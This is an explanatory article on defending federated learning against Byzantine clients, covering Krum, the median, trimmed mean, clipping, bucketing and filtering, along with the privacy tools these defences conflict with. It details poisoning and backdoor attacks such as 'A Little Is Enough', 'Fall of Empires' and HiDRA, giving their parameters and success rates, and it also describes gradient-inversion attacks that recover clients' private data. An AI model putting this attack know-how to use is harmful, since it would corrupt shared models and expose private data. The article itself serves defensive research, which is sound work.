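# Robust aggregation and majority voting against Byzantine clients in federated learning, and what they cost in privacy and computation

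## Why one lying client can spoil an average

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many devices or organisations hold, without their sharing that data. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server then combines the changes. Phone keyboards such as Google's Gboard learn to predict words this way. The method also suits hospitals and banks, because the law often forbids them from pooling their records.

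Because the data stays with the clients, the server cannot directly check whether a change is genuine, and a faulty or hostile client can send anything. Robust aggregation rules, which include majority votes, combine the changes so that a minority of bad ones does limited damage. Most of these rules compare the clients' changes with one another, which puts privacy at risk because a single client's change can reveal its private data.

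### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of each round, the server sends the current model, a list of d numbers called parameters, to a selection of clients. Each client uses its own examples to compute a gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction reduces this error.

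In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, each client sends one gradient and the server takes the step. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each client takes many steps before sending its result. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments. A client's update is the gradient or parameter change it sends. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, applies the average to the model and begins the next round.

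Real models have millions of parameters, but a single parameter is enough to show the problem. Suppose five clients hold the same number of training examples, and four honest ones send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The mean of these is 1.075. If the fifth client sends a false update of 10, the mean of all five is 2.86, more than twice the largest honest update. The median, the middle value when the updates are sorted, is 1.1.

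The choice of 10 was arbitrary. A client that knows the other four updates add up to 4.3 can make the average equal any number U by sending 5U − 4.3. To make the average −3, for instance, it sends −19.3. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that if the server computes a weighted sum of the updates in which every weight is nonzero, a single client can force the result to be any vector, whatever the number of parameters. Choosing different nonzero weights therefore does not help, and the server would have to know who the liar is to give that client a weight of zero.

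### Byzantine clients and the limit of one half

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

A client can become Byzantine without malice, for example through a crashed process or wrong labels. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine clients know the server's rule and every honest update, and act together. Few real attackers know that much, but a guarantee that holds under this assumption also covers every weaker attacker and every accident.

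If f of the n clients in a round are Byzantine, no aggregation rule can work once f reaches n/2. Suppose two of four clients send 1 and the other two send 10, and either pair could be the honest one. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and in at least one of them that answer misses the honest value by 4.5 or more. Replacing 10 with a million raises this minimum error to about 500,000. Attackers who control more than half of the clients have an even easier task, because they can pose as the honest majority.

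### How to measure robustness

Below one half, rules differ in how close they stay to the honest mean. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the measure that much of the later literature uses. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every list of n updates and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − m_S‖² ≤ κ · v_S

Here S stands for the set of honest clients, m_S is the mean of their updates, and v_S is their variance, the average squared distance of those updates from m_S. The inequality bounds the squared distance between the output and the honest mean by κ times the variance of the honest updates. It has to hold for every choice of S because the server cannot tell which clients are honest.

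In the five-number example, the honest values have a variance of about 0.022. The median differs from the honest mean by 0.025, so its squared error is about 0.03 times that variance. For the average, the ratio is about 146, and it has no upper limit because the liar can always send a larger number. Averaging is therefore not (f, κ)-robust for any κ.

The median's 0.03 understates its κ, which must hold for the worst possible list of updates. Suppose five clients, one of them Byzantine, send the updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the Byzantine client sent the 1, the honest updates are identical, so their variance is zero and the rule must output 0. But the Byzantine client may have sent one of the zeros. The honest updates are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with mean 0.25 and variance 0.1875, and the same output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, one third of the variance. So no rule can have κ below 1/3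 with five clients, one of them Byzantine.

In general, this floor is f/(n − 2f). It equals 1/8 when a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, 2 when four tenths are, and 24.5 at 49 percent. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which its guarantee holds, which gives each rule a single number to compare with the floor. They also show that several earlier values of κ that researchers had thought were tight were in fact loose.

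### What differences between honest clients do

The guarantee is relative to the variance among honest clients' updates, which can be large. If one person types in slang and another writes legal letters, their honest updates pull the model in different directions. McMahan and colleagues treat this heterogeneity as a normal property of federated data, in which no one user's data represents the whole population.

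If the honest updates are instead −2, 0, 3 and 3.3, their mean is still 1.075. The liar still sends 10, but the median is now 3, which misses the honest mean by 1.925 instead of 0.025. The honest variance has risen from 0.022 to 4.8, which loosens the bound. A subtler liar could send 3.2, which nobody could distinguish from an honest update, while the honest −2 looks suspicious. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such rules, warn that robust rules can mistake honest updates for outliers and discard them. This harms clients with unusual data, because the model never learns from their examples.

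More training does not remove this error. For gradient descent with a robust rule, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues bound the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, which would be zero at the end of perfect training. Their bound is the sum of 4κG², which stays the same however long training runs, and a term inversely proportional to the number of rounds. Here G² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients. No algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·G².

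Heterogeneity can also lower the number of Byzantine clients that any rule can tolerate. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) let the variance of the honest gradients grow with the squared length of their average, at a rate B². They consider this more realistic than a fixed cap on the variance, which does not hold even for ordinary least-squares regression. The Byzantine fraction must then stay below 1/(2 + B²) instead of 1/2, so when B = 1, no rule can tolerate a third of the clients being Byzantine.

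Training can recover exactly the model that the honest clients would have produced alone only if there is redundancy among those clients. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) gives the precise condition. For n clients, up to f of them Byzantine, it amounts to requiring that any n − 2f honest clients determine the same best model as the whole honest group.

### Why an update is private

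Robust aggregation would be easier if clients did not mind showing their updates, but an update can reveal private data. As a crude example, McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that when a model works from simple word counts, the nonzero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

Neural network gradients also leak input data, as an example with one artificial neuron shows. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a number called the bias, and passes the total on if it is positive. Suppose the inputs are the brightness of two pixels, 0.2 and 0.7, and the model's error changes with the neuron's total at a rate of −0.5. The gradient for each weight is this rate times the matching input, which gives −0.1 and −0.35. The gradient for the bias is the rate itself, −0.5. Anyone who has the gradient can divide the weight entries by the bias entry to recover the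 pixel values, 0.2 and 0.7.

Clients usually compute a gradient over a batch of examples, so each neuron's entries mix all the examples that activate it. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that can recover individual examples from this mixture. The attack finds neurons that only one example activates, recovers that example by division and subtracts its contribution from the gradient. The subtraction can leave other neurons with only one example, so the attack repeats these steps.

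A server that only read the gradient, without tampering with the model, recovered 99.7 percent of the ImageNet photographs in batches of 64, 94.7 percent in batches of 128, and 17.5 percent in batches of 256. It recovered fewer of the handwritten digits from MNIST, 48 percent in batches of 64 and under 2 percent in batches of 128. These results are for a two-layer network and FedSGD, where each client sends one gradient.

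In an older attack, described in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) start from random data, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the data until this gradient matches the client's. They recovered images almost pixel for pixel and sentences almost word for word. FedAvg is harder to attack because clients train locally for several rounds before each report, which *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found was enough to resist attacks that match gradients. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which mostly tested batches of one example and let the attacker know the labels, describes its results as an unprotected worst case. How much an update leaks therefore depends heavily on the set-up, which the server usually chooses.

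### Hiding updates and blurring them

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. In a common form, clients hide their updates with random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C hold updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers are 4 for A and B, −7 for A and C, and 2.5 for B and C.

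- A sends 0.9 + 4 − 7 = −2.1.
- B sends 1.0 − 4 + 2.5 = −0.5.
- C sends 1.1 + 7 − 2.5 = 5.6.

The three messages add up to 3.0, the true sum, while each message alone looks random. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value reveals nothing. If C loses its connection halfway, its masks no longer cancel and the sum is useless, so protocols need a way to recover the missing masks.

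Secret sharing can split the secret 7 among three parties by choosing a random slope, say 3, and forming the line 7 + 3x. The parties receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can draw the line and read the secret off at x = 0. One party alone cannot, because a line through its single point can have any value at x = 0. If a polynomial of degree t replaces the line, t + 1 shares recover the secret and t shares reveal nothing.

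The parties can also add secrets by adding their shares. If they share a second secret, 4, with the line 4 + 5x, their new shares are 9, 14 and 19. Each party adds its two shares without revealing them, and the totals, 19, 27 and 35, lie on a line that starts at 11, the sum of the secrets.

Multi-party computation builds on this to compute any function of several parties' secret inputs while revealing only the result. Addition takes almost no work, as the example shows. Multiplying two shared numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, and comparing them takes many multiplications. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, call sorting and comparison "notoriously expensive" in encrypted form.

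None of these tools protects the result itself, and a sum or a trained model can still betray whether someone's data went into it. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two collections of data D and D′ that differ only in one client's data, and for any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

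Someone who studies the output can then learn little about whether that client took part. One client's data can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10, plus a small allowance δ. The definition can also protect a single record instead of a client's whole dataset.

The total amount of noise depends on who adds it. A trusted server can add it once, to the sum. If the clients trust nobody, each must add enough noise to hide its own update, and the sum of n updates then carries n times the noise variance. As a rough guide to the effect on accuracy, the weakest noise that stopped the attack in tests by Zhu and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, from 76.3 to about 46 percent.

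### The conflict, and what to count

Robust rules compare updates, but the privacy tools hide or blur them. Suppose client C in the masking example lies and reports 10 instead of 1.1. After masking, it sends 14.5. The server obtains a sum of 11.9, and nothing in the three messages shows which client lied. The server cannot take a median of the updates either, because it can recover only their sum.

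With local noise, the server can still see every update, but comparing them is much less effective. If each of the four honest clients in the first example adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the expected variance of their updates rises from 0.022 to about 3. This loosens the robustness bound nearly 140-fold, and a lie of 4 or 5 no longer stands out.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, cite an experiment on a keyboard model with 20,000 clients that used both secure aggregation and client-side noise. Two compromised phones made the model suggest the attacker's chosen words with 94 percent success. They argue that no system can be robust, private and efficient at once against worst-case attackers, and that designers should openly relax some assumption. Running the robust rule inside a multi-party computation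 keeps the updates secret but requires more computation and messages. Having clients add noise before aggregation takes little computation but reduces accuracy, and no rule can avoid that loss entirely.

Any comparison of defences therefore has to include the server's computation, the clients' computation, communication, accuracy, and what the system reveals. Plain averaging is the baseline. One network that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 parameters, so with 100 clients the server performs about 166 million additions per round. Each client trains as usual and uploads about 6.7 megabytes, at four bytes per parameter. The upload takes about seven seconds at one megabyte per second, the fastest rate that McMahan and colleagues expect of a typical client.

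A rule that compares every pair of updates must handle 4,950 pairs and about 8.2 billion differences between single parameters. A data centre can do this easily when it can see the numbers. If the numbers are secret-shared, the same comparisons may also require work and messages from the clients' phones, which have slow connections and limited power. Accuracy can fall even when nobody attacks, because the rule discards honest updates or the noise obscures them. Even if every update is hidden, the server may still learn the distances between updates or a count of votes, both of which depend on the clients' data.

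## Krum and the median: comparing updates in the open

In the set of updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10, the false update, 10, stands out because it is far from the other four. Blanchard and colleagues built the aggregation rule Krum on this observation in 2017 and proved it robust under certain conditions. Krum, the median and most later robust rules need a server that can read every update exactly as the client sent it.

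### How Krum chooses an update

A natural first attempt is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This tolerates one Byzantine client but not two. Suppose a fifth honest client sends 1.2 and two Byzantine clients send 20 and 114.5. The 114.5 is too far from the other updates to be picked, but it raises the average of all seven to exactly 20. The average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks the other Byzantine client's update of 20.

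Another option is to search for the most tightly packed group of n − f updates. Blanchard and colleagues rejected this because it requires too much computation. With 100 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ groups to check.

Krum keeps the distances but ignores the remote updates:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates, which is the sum of the squared differences over all d parameters.
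2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

In the five-client example f is 1, so each score covers two neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 0.9 are 1.0 and 1.1, so it scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The update 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, 1.1 scores 0.05 and 1.3 scores 0.13. The false update scores 75.69 + 79.21 = 154.9. Krum picks 1.0, which has the lowest score and is 0.075 below the honest mean of 1.075. The trick with seven clients also fails. Each score there covers three neighbours, so the update 20 scores more than 1,000, while 1.1 scores 0.06.

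Krum requires n to be at least 2f + 3. The score of a Byzantine client's update then includes at least two honest neighbours, because at most f − 1 of the other clients are Byzantine. The update must be close to honest updates to be selected, which limits the harm it can do.

Krum's proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source and that the noise in their gradients is small compared with the true gradient. Under these assumptions, the direction Krum chooses is right on average, and training reaches a region where the gradient is small. The noise condition becomes harder to meet as the model grows, a problem that the later filter RandEigen addresses.

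### Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Krum discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, setting m = 4 leaves out only the 10 and gives 1.075, the mean of the honest updates. Setting m = 3 also drops the 1.3 and gives 1.0.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a slower version, which runs Krum m times and removes the winner each time. They left open whether scoring the updates only once is safe. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is, for scores that cover one more neighbour than the original scores. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, no rule can have a robustness coefficient κ below 0.125. By their formulas, Krum's κ is between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's, with m = 90, is between 0.5 and 2.6. The ranges overlap, so Krum could still be the better rule here, but practitioners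 have long preferred Multi-Krum because it does better in experiments. The lower limit on Krum's κ stays near 1 however few clients are Byzantine, because Krum outputs a single client's update, which is a noisy estimate of the mean.

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values that the clients sent. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it removes the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. In the example, it averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 to get about 1.13. Neither rule computes distances between whole updates, and the result can be a vector that no client sent. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change.

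The table below adds the harder example from the previous section, in which the honest updates are −2, 0, 3 and 3.3 and the liar sends 3.2. The mean of the honest updates is 1.075 in both cases.

| Rule | Similar honest updates, liar sends 10 | Differing honest updates, liar sends 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.86 | 1.50 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | 1.08 | 2.38 |
| Median | 1.10 | 3.00 |
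| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 2.07 |

In the second column, Krum picks the Byzantine client's update, Multi-Krum discards the honest update of −2, and the plain average comes closest to the true value.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Krum's work grows with n²d because the server compares every pair of updates. The median and the trimmed mean take about nd steps, apart from a logarithmic factor for sorting. For the network with 1.66 million parameters, going from 100 to 1,000 clients raises Krum's work from 8.2 billion differences to about 830 billion, while the median requires sorting 1.66 billion numbers at 1,000 clients. The clients only do their usual training and upload.

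Krum and the median sacrifice privacy because the server reads every update. A later system, BREA, runs Krum on updates that the server cannot read, but this takes much more computation.

### Small lies that add up

The first tests of Krum used MNIST and spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. The attackers sent the opposite of the true gradient, greatly scaled up, and Krum withstood them. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that Krum lagged far behind averaging when nobody attacked and showed an advantage only once a third of the clients were Byzantine.

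Two attacks from 2019 changed opinion more. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can succeed with small deviations from honest updates. The Byzantine clients first train honestly and pool their results to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter, so they don't need to see the honest clients' updates. Then they all send the same update, μ + zσ in every parameter, with z small enough to stay within the spread of honest updates.

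Suppose 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine and all send the same value. That value becomes the median if two honest clients' values lie even further out, since 26 of the 50 values then lie at or beyond it. Baruch and colleagues therefore set the shift to 1.75 standard deviations, which exceeds 48/50, or 96 percent, of a normal distribution. This is slightly optimistic, because only 26 clients are honest and on average one of them lies beyond that point. They tested the defences with shifts of 1 and 1.5 standard deviations to leave room for error.

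Krum is even easier to manipulate. If the noise is independent, the squared distance between two honest values for the same parameter averages 2σ². A false value at μ + σ has the same average squared distance from an honest value, but zero distance from its own copies. With ten Byzantine clients among 51, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. Nine of the false update's neighbours are copies, so its score is about 60σ² per parameter, against 78σ² for an honest update. Krum picks the false update because it selects the lowest score.

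Baruch and colleagues tested this with 51 clients and a small network of about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The network reached 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the clients Byzantine and z = 1, accuracy fell to roughly 20 percent with Krum, 33 percent with the trimmed mean and 43 percent with the plain average. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only one client in twenty was Byzantine. Averaging did best because the honest majority's updates diluted the malicious ones, although a single client with a huge update would still have ruined the average.

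The same method can plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. With 12 of the 51 clients Byzantine and z = 0.2, the attackers trained the model to misclassify images with a bright square in the corner. This worked on 95 percent of such images under Krum, 81 percent under the trimmed mean and 7 percent under plain averaging. Accuracy on normal images fell to 52.5 percent under Krum and 55.6 percent under the trimmed mean, a drop that a server training a new model might not detect.

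*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) showed that bounding the distance between the output and the honest mean does not guarantee that the output points in the right direction. Near the end of training, the honest mean is close to zero but the noise remains, so an output within the permitted distance can point the wrong way and make the model worse. In the paper's attack, the Byzantine clients send the honest mean multiplied by −ε.

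In one of their examples, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three Byzantine clients all send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. The false updates each score 0.0244 and the best honest update scores 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1 and the model moves in the wrong direction.

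Even large false updates can shift the median. If the honest updates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the false ones are −4 and −2, the median of all five is −0.1, while the mean of the honest updates is 0.1. The median shifts because both false values are below the honest ones, and how far below makes no difference.

Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and began the attack after a period of normal training. Krum failed with ε at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at 10, because the false updates were too far from the honest ones. The median failed with both small and large ε. These tests used 11 Byzantine clients against Krum and 12 against the median, the most each rule allows with 25 clients, so they give little evidence of what a handful of attackers could do.

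### Giving the clients a memory

A small push does damage because it repeats. If the combined update has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a push of 0.1 can't be distinguished from the noise in any single round. Over 100 rounds, the noise largely cancels, leaving a total of about 2, while the pushes add up to 10.

No rule that ignores earlier rounds can prevent this. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that such a rule can leave an error of at least the order of (f/n)σ²/μ, where σ² is the noise variance of one client's gradient and μ is now how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best point. This error remains however many rounds are run, even if all honest clients have the same kind of data.

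Their remedy is client momentum. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends this average, m, instead of the latest gradient g:

m ← (1 − β)g + βm

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten rounds. If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging reduces its standard deviation to about 0.23 times that of a single gradient. Averaging does not shrink a bias that stays the same every round, so a false update that was one standard deviation from the honest mean is now more than four away, and a robust rule can reject it. Each client must store one extra vector but uploads no more than before.

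Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine in most runs and 11 under the *Fall of Empires* attack. Momentum generally helped every rule they tried, and it helped most against the two attacks from 2019.

The proof assumes that the same clients are Byzantine throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes how, when an attacker moves from one client to another, the client that has become honest again still carries false gradients in its running average, so several clients can send biased updates at once. In a simulation with three clients and 3,000 rounds, training with momentum drifted away from the best model with both averaging and the median as the aggregation rule.

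### Making honest updates more alike

Momentum averages out the noise within each client's updates, but not the lasting differences between clients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduces an attack called mimic that exploits these differences. All the Byzantine clients copy the update of one honest client, so they send nothing unusual, but that client's data gets far too much weight.

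One experiment used MNIST with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. When the honest clients had similar data, Krum reached 90.4 percent accuracy and the median 90.8. When each honest client held only some of the digits, Krum fell to 37.3 percent and the median to 64.3, while the plain average stayed at 92.7.

In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, groups them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging divides the variance between honest inputs by s. However, one Byzantine client contaminates its whole bucket, so the fraction of Byzantine inputs can rise by a factor of s. With s = 2, a rule that otherwise tolerates almost half of the clients being Byzantine may tolerate only a quarter.

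The updates −2, 0, 3, 3.2 and 3.3 have a median of 3. With s = 2, there are 15 ways to divide them into two pairs and a single update. Across these 15 ways, the median of the bucket averages has a mean of 1.68, much closer to the honest mean of 1.075. But it ranges from 0.5 to 3.15 depending on the shuffle, so an unlucky round can be slightly worse than no bucketing. In the mimic test, buckets of two raised Krum from 37.3 to 53.2 percent and the median from 64.3 to 78.6 percent, both still well below the plain average.

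Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, does not depend on chance. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the same example, −2 and 0 both become 1.05 and the other three all become 2.375, so the median falls from 3 to 2.375 in every round. Mixing brings back the work of comparing every pair of updates, even if the rule that follows is the median, which needs little computation.

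If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, mixing guarantees a coefficient of at most 8f(1 + κ)/(n − f). With one Byzantine client in 100, Krum's bound falls from about 6.1 to 0.6. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula improves on κ only when the Byzantine fraction is below κ/(8 + 9κ). That limit is always less than one ninth. Above it, mixing may still help in practice, but the formula no longer guarantees an improvement.

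### Limiting each update's pull

A server can also accept every update and limit how far each one can pull the result. Centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced together with client momentum, starts from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result. The server computes each update's difference from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and adds the average difference to v.

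Take the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10, with v = 1 and τ = 0.5. Their differences from v are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 9, and clipping reduces the 9 to 0.5. The average of the clipped differences is 0.16, and adding it to v gives 1.16. One client can shift the result by at most τ/n, which is 0.1 here, however large its update is.

The computation for centered clipping grows only with nd, the number of clients times the number of model parameters. Its result is a sum, so Karimireddy and colleagues consider a single clipping step compatible with secure aggregation, although the system would still need a way to stop a Byzantine client from ignoring the clipping limit. Under the mimic attack on heterogeneous data, centered clipping reached 91.5 percent accuracy without bucketing and 92.6 percent with it, the best of the robust rules in that test.

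In centered clipping, the server announces the reference point to everyone. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) adapts the two 2019 attacks to use this knowledge to get past the clipping. The right clipping radius also depends on the spread of the honest updates, which the server does not know and which changes during training.

Adaptive clipping sets a new limit each round from the updates themselves. In adaptive robust clipping, the server shortens some of the longest updates to the length of the longest one left, then applies the median or another robust rule. The number it shortens depends on n and f. With five clients, one of them Byzantine, that number is one, so the server would cut the 10 to 1.3 before applying the rule.

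### Tests with heterogeneous data since 2025

Researchers long tested each rule with their own code, attacks and settings, which made results hard to compare. González and colleagues built the ByzFL library so that the rules could be tested under the same conditions. It includes Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and centered clipping. It also includes bucketing, mixing and adaptive robust clipping, which are applied before aggregation. A user can set how much the clients' data differ.

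The library also strengthens the two attacks from 2019. In each round it tries a range of values for z or ε and keeps the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest mean. It records the model's highest accuracy during training under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. This is a harsher standard than testing against a single attack, but it is lenient toward models that train well and then collapse, because they are still scored on their peak accuracy.

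In an example with ten honest clients, two Byzantine clients and highly heterogeneous data, the trimmed mean did well against the tuned version of *A Little Is Enough* but poorly against two other attacks, even when both clipping and mixing were applied first. A defence that works against one attack can therefore fail against another on the same data.

*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that the two old attacks become much more effective when the attacker calibrates them to the larger variance of heterogeneous data, and that they often beat Min-Max and Min-Sum, which were designed for such data. The table above shows why. The honest updates have a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the first example and 2.2 in the second, so an attacker who stays one standard deviation from the mean can move almost fifteen times as far from it in the second. Momentum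 does not remove this advantage, because the differences between honest updates persist from round to round.

The rules rank somewhat differently by theoretical guarantee than by popularity. When a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, the formulas listed by Wang and colleagues give upper bounds on κ of 6.75 for Krum, about 5.1 for the median, 1.0 for centered clipping and 0.84 for the trimmed mean. The bound for clipping assumes a radius based on the honest variance and the distance from the reference point to the honest mean, neither of which the server can observe.

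Wang and colleagues also found that centered clipping fails against very large false updates when data are highly heterogeneous or many clients are Byzantine. A clipped false update still shifts the result, and if all the attackers push in the same direction, the result moves away from the honest mean even when it started there. The rule Wang and colleagues propose gives no weight to any update beyond the radius. In the example with v = 1 and τ = 0.5, it excludes the 10, and repeated steps lead to 1.075, the honest mean. They report better accuracy than competing rules in most of their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. But the rule also ignores an honest client's update if unusual data put it beyond the radius, whereas clipping would keep a shortened version.

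## RandEigen: filtering updates to large models

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The error in each parameter is small, but a neural network has millions, so the errors add up to a large error in the whole update. Iterative filtering avoids this by checking combinations of parameters. It used to be too slow for neural networks, but RandEigen, an algorithm from 2025, speeds it up.

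### How small errors add up

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine, and the honest values for each parameter follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the Byzantine clients all send very large values, the median of the 100 values lies between the 50th and 51st lowest honest values instead of the 45th and 46th. This raises it by only about 0.14, but the Byzantine clients can do the same to every parameter at once. Because the squared errors add up, the total error grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, the median moves by about √(1,000,000 × 0.14²) = 140.

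Other distributions with the same variance can produce larger errors than the normal distribution. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena explain in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) that the error in each parameter can reach the order of √(f/n), which here is 0.32, or 316 in total.

The robustness coefficient κ does not reflect this growth, because it multiplies the total variance, which also sums over all parameters. In the example the total variance is a million, so a rule with κ = 1 may miss the honest mean by 1,000. Work on filtering uses a stricter measure, the largest variance along any one direction, where a direction is a fixed weighted combination of parameters. In the example this variance is 1. The best rules keep the error within a fixed multiple of its square root, however many parameters the model has. One such rule, the Tukey median, extends the median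 to many dimensions but takes far too long to compute when there are many parameters.

### Filtering along the direction of greatest variation

For example, a model might have 100 parameters and thousands of clients, whose honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A tenth of the clients compute an honest update and then add 1 to every parameter. Their values look normal on any single parameter, because many honest values are also 1 above the mean. But the shift is √100 = 10 standard deviations along the direction in which all parameters rise equally. The variance of all the updates is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10 along this direction and still 1 in perpendicular directions.

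Iterative filtering searches for such directions:

1. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance along it is below a preset threshold, the server averages the remaining updates and stops.
3. Otherwise, it measures how far each update lies from the mean along this direction. It removes updates at random, with a probability proportional to that distance, so the farthest one always goes.
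4. It starts again with the remaining updates, for at most 2f passes.

The repetition matters because attackers can spread their false updates over several directions. The filtering also removes some honest updates, which does little harm as long as no small group of honest clients has much influence on the average.

Low variance limits the damage malicious updates can do. If a small fraction p of the updates lies at a distance D from the rest, they move the average by pD and add about pD² to the variance. If the filter limits the added variance to V, D is at most √(V/p), so the average moves by at most √(pV). With p = 0.1 and V = 9, that is about 0.95, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

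### The HiDRA attack

Finding the direction is the slowest step. The exact method tabulates how every pair of parameters varies together, and its computation grows with d³. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic growth, a million parameters would take almost five years per pass, and the table would fill four terabytes. Approximate methods can find the direction in about n²d steps, the same growth as Krum's, which is practical for a server with 100 clients but not with many thousands.

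Programmers therefore split each update into blocks of about 1,000 parameters and filtered each block separately. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HiDRA, that exploits this shortcut. In each block, the Byzantine clients all send the same values, shifted from the honest mean toward zero. They choose the largest shift that keeps the variance below the threshold, so the filter removes nothing.

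The threshold has to be well above the honest variance, or the filter would discard many honest updates. Common settings are between 4.5 and 9 times that variance. At the lower setting, if a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, their updates can lie about 4.5 standard deviations from the honest mean, which moves the average of one block by about 0.91 standard deviations. A model with a million parameters has 1,000 blocks, and their errors combine to 0.91 × √1,000, or about 29 standard deviations. The error therefore grows with √d, as it does for the median.

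The attack pushes the average towards zero, so the model learns almost nothing. In several tests where a fifth of the clients were Byzantine, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to below 10 percent, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points.

### A faster search and no threshold

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RandEigen, which keeps the structure of the filter but changes how it finds the direction and when it stops. Kolluri and Saxena, two of HiDRA's inventors, also worked on this defence.

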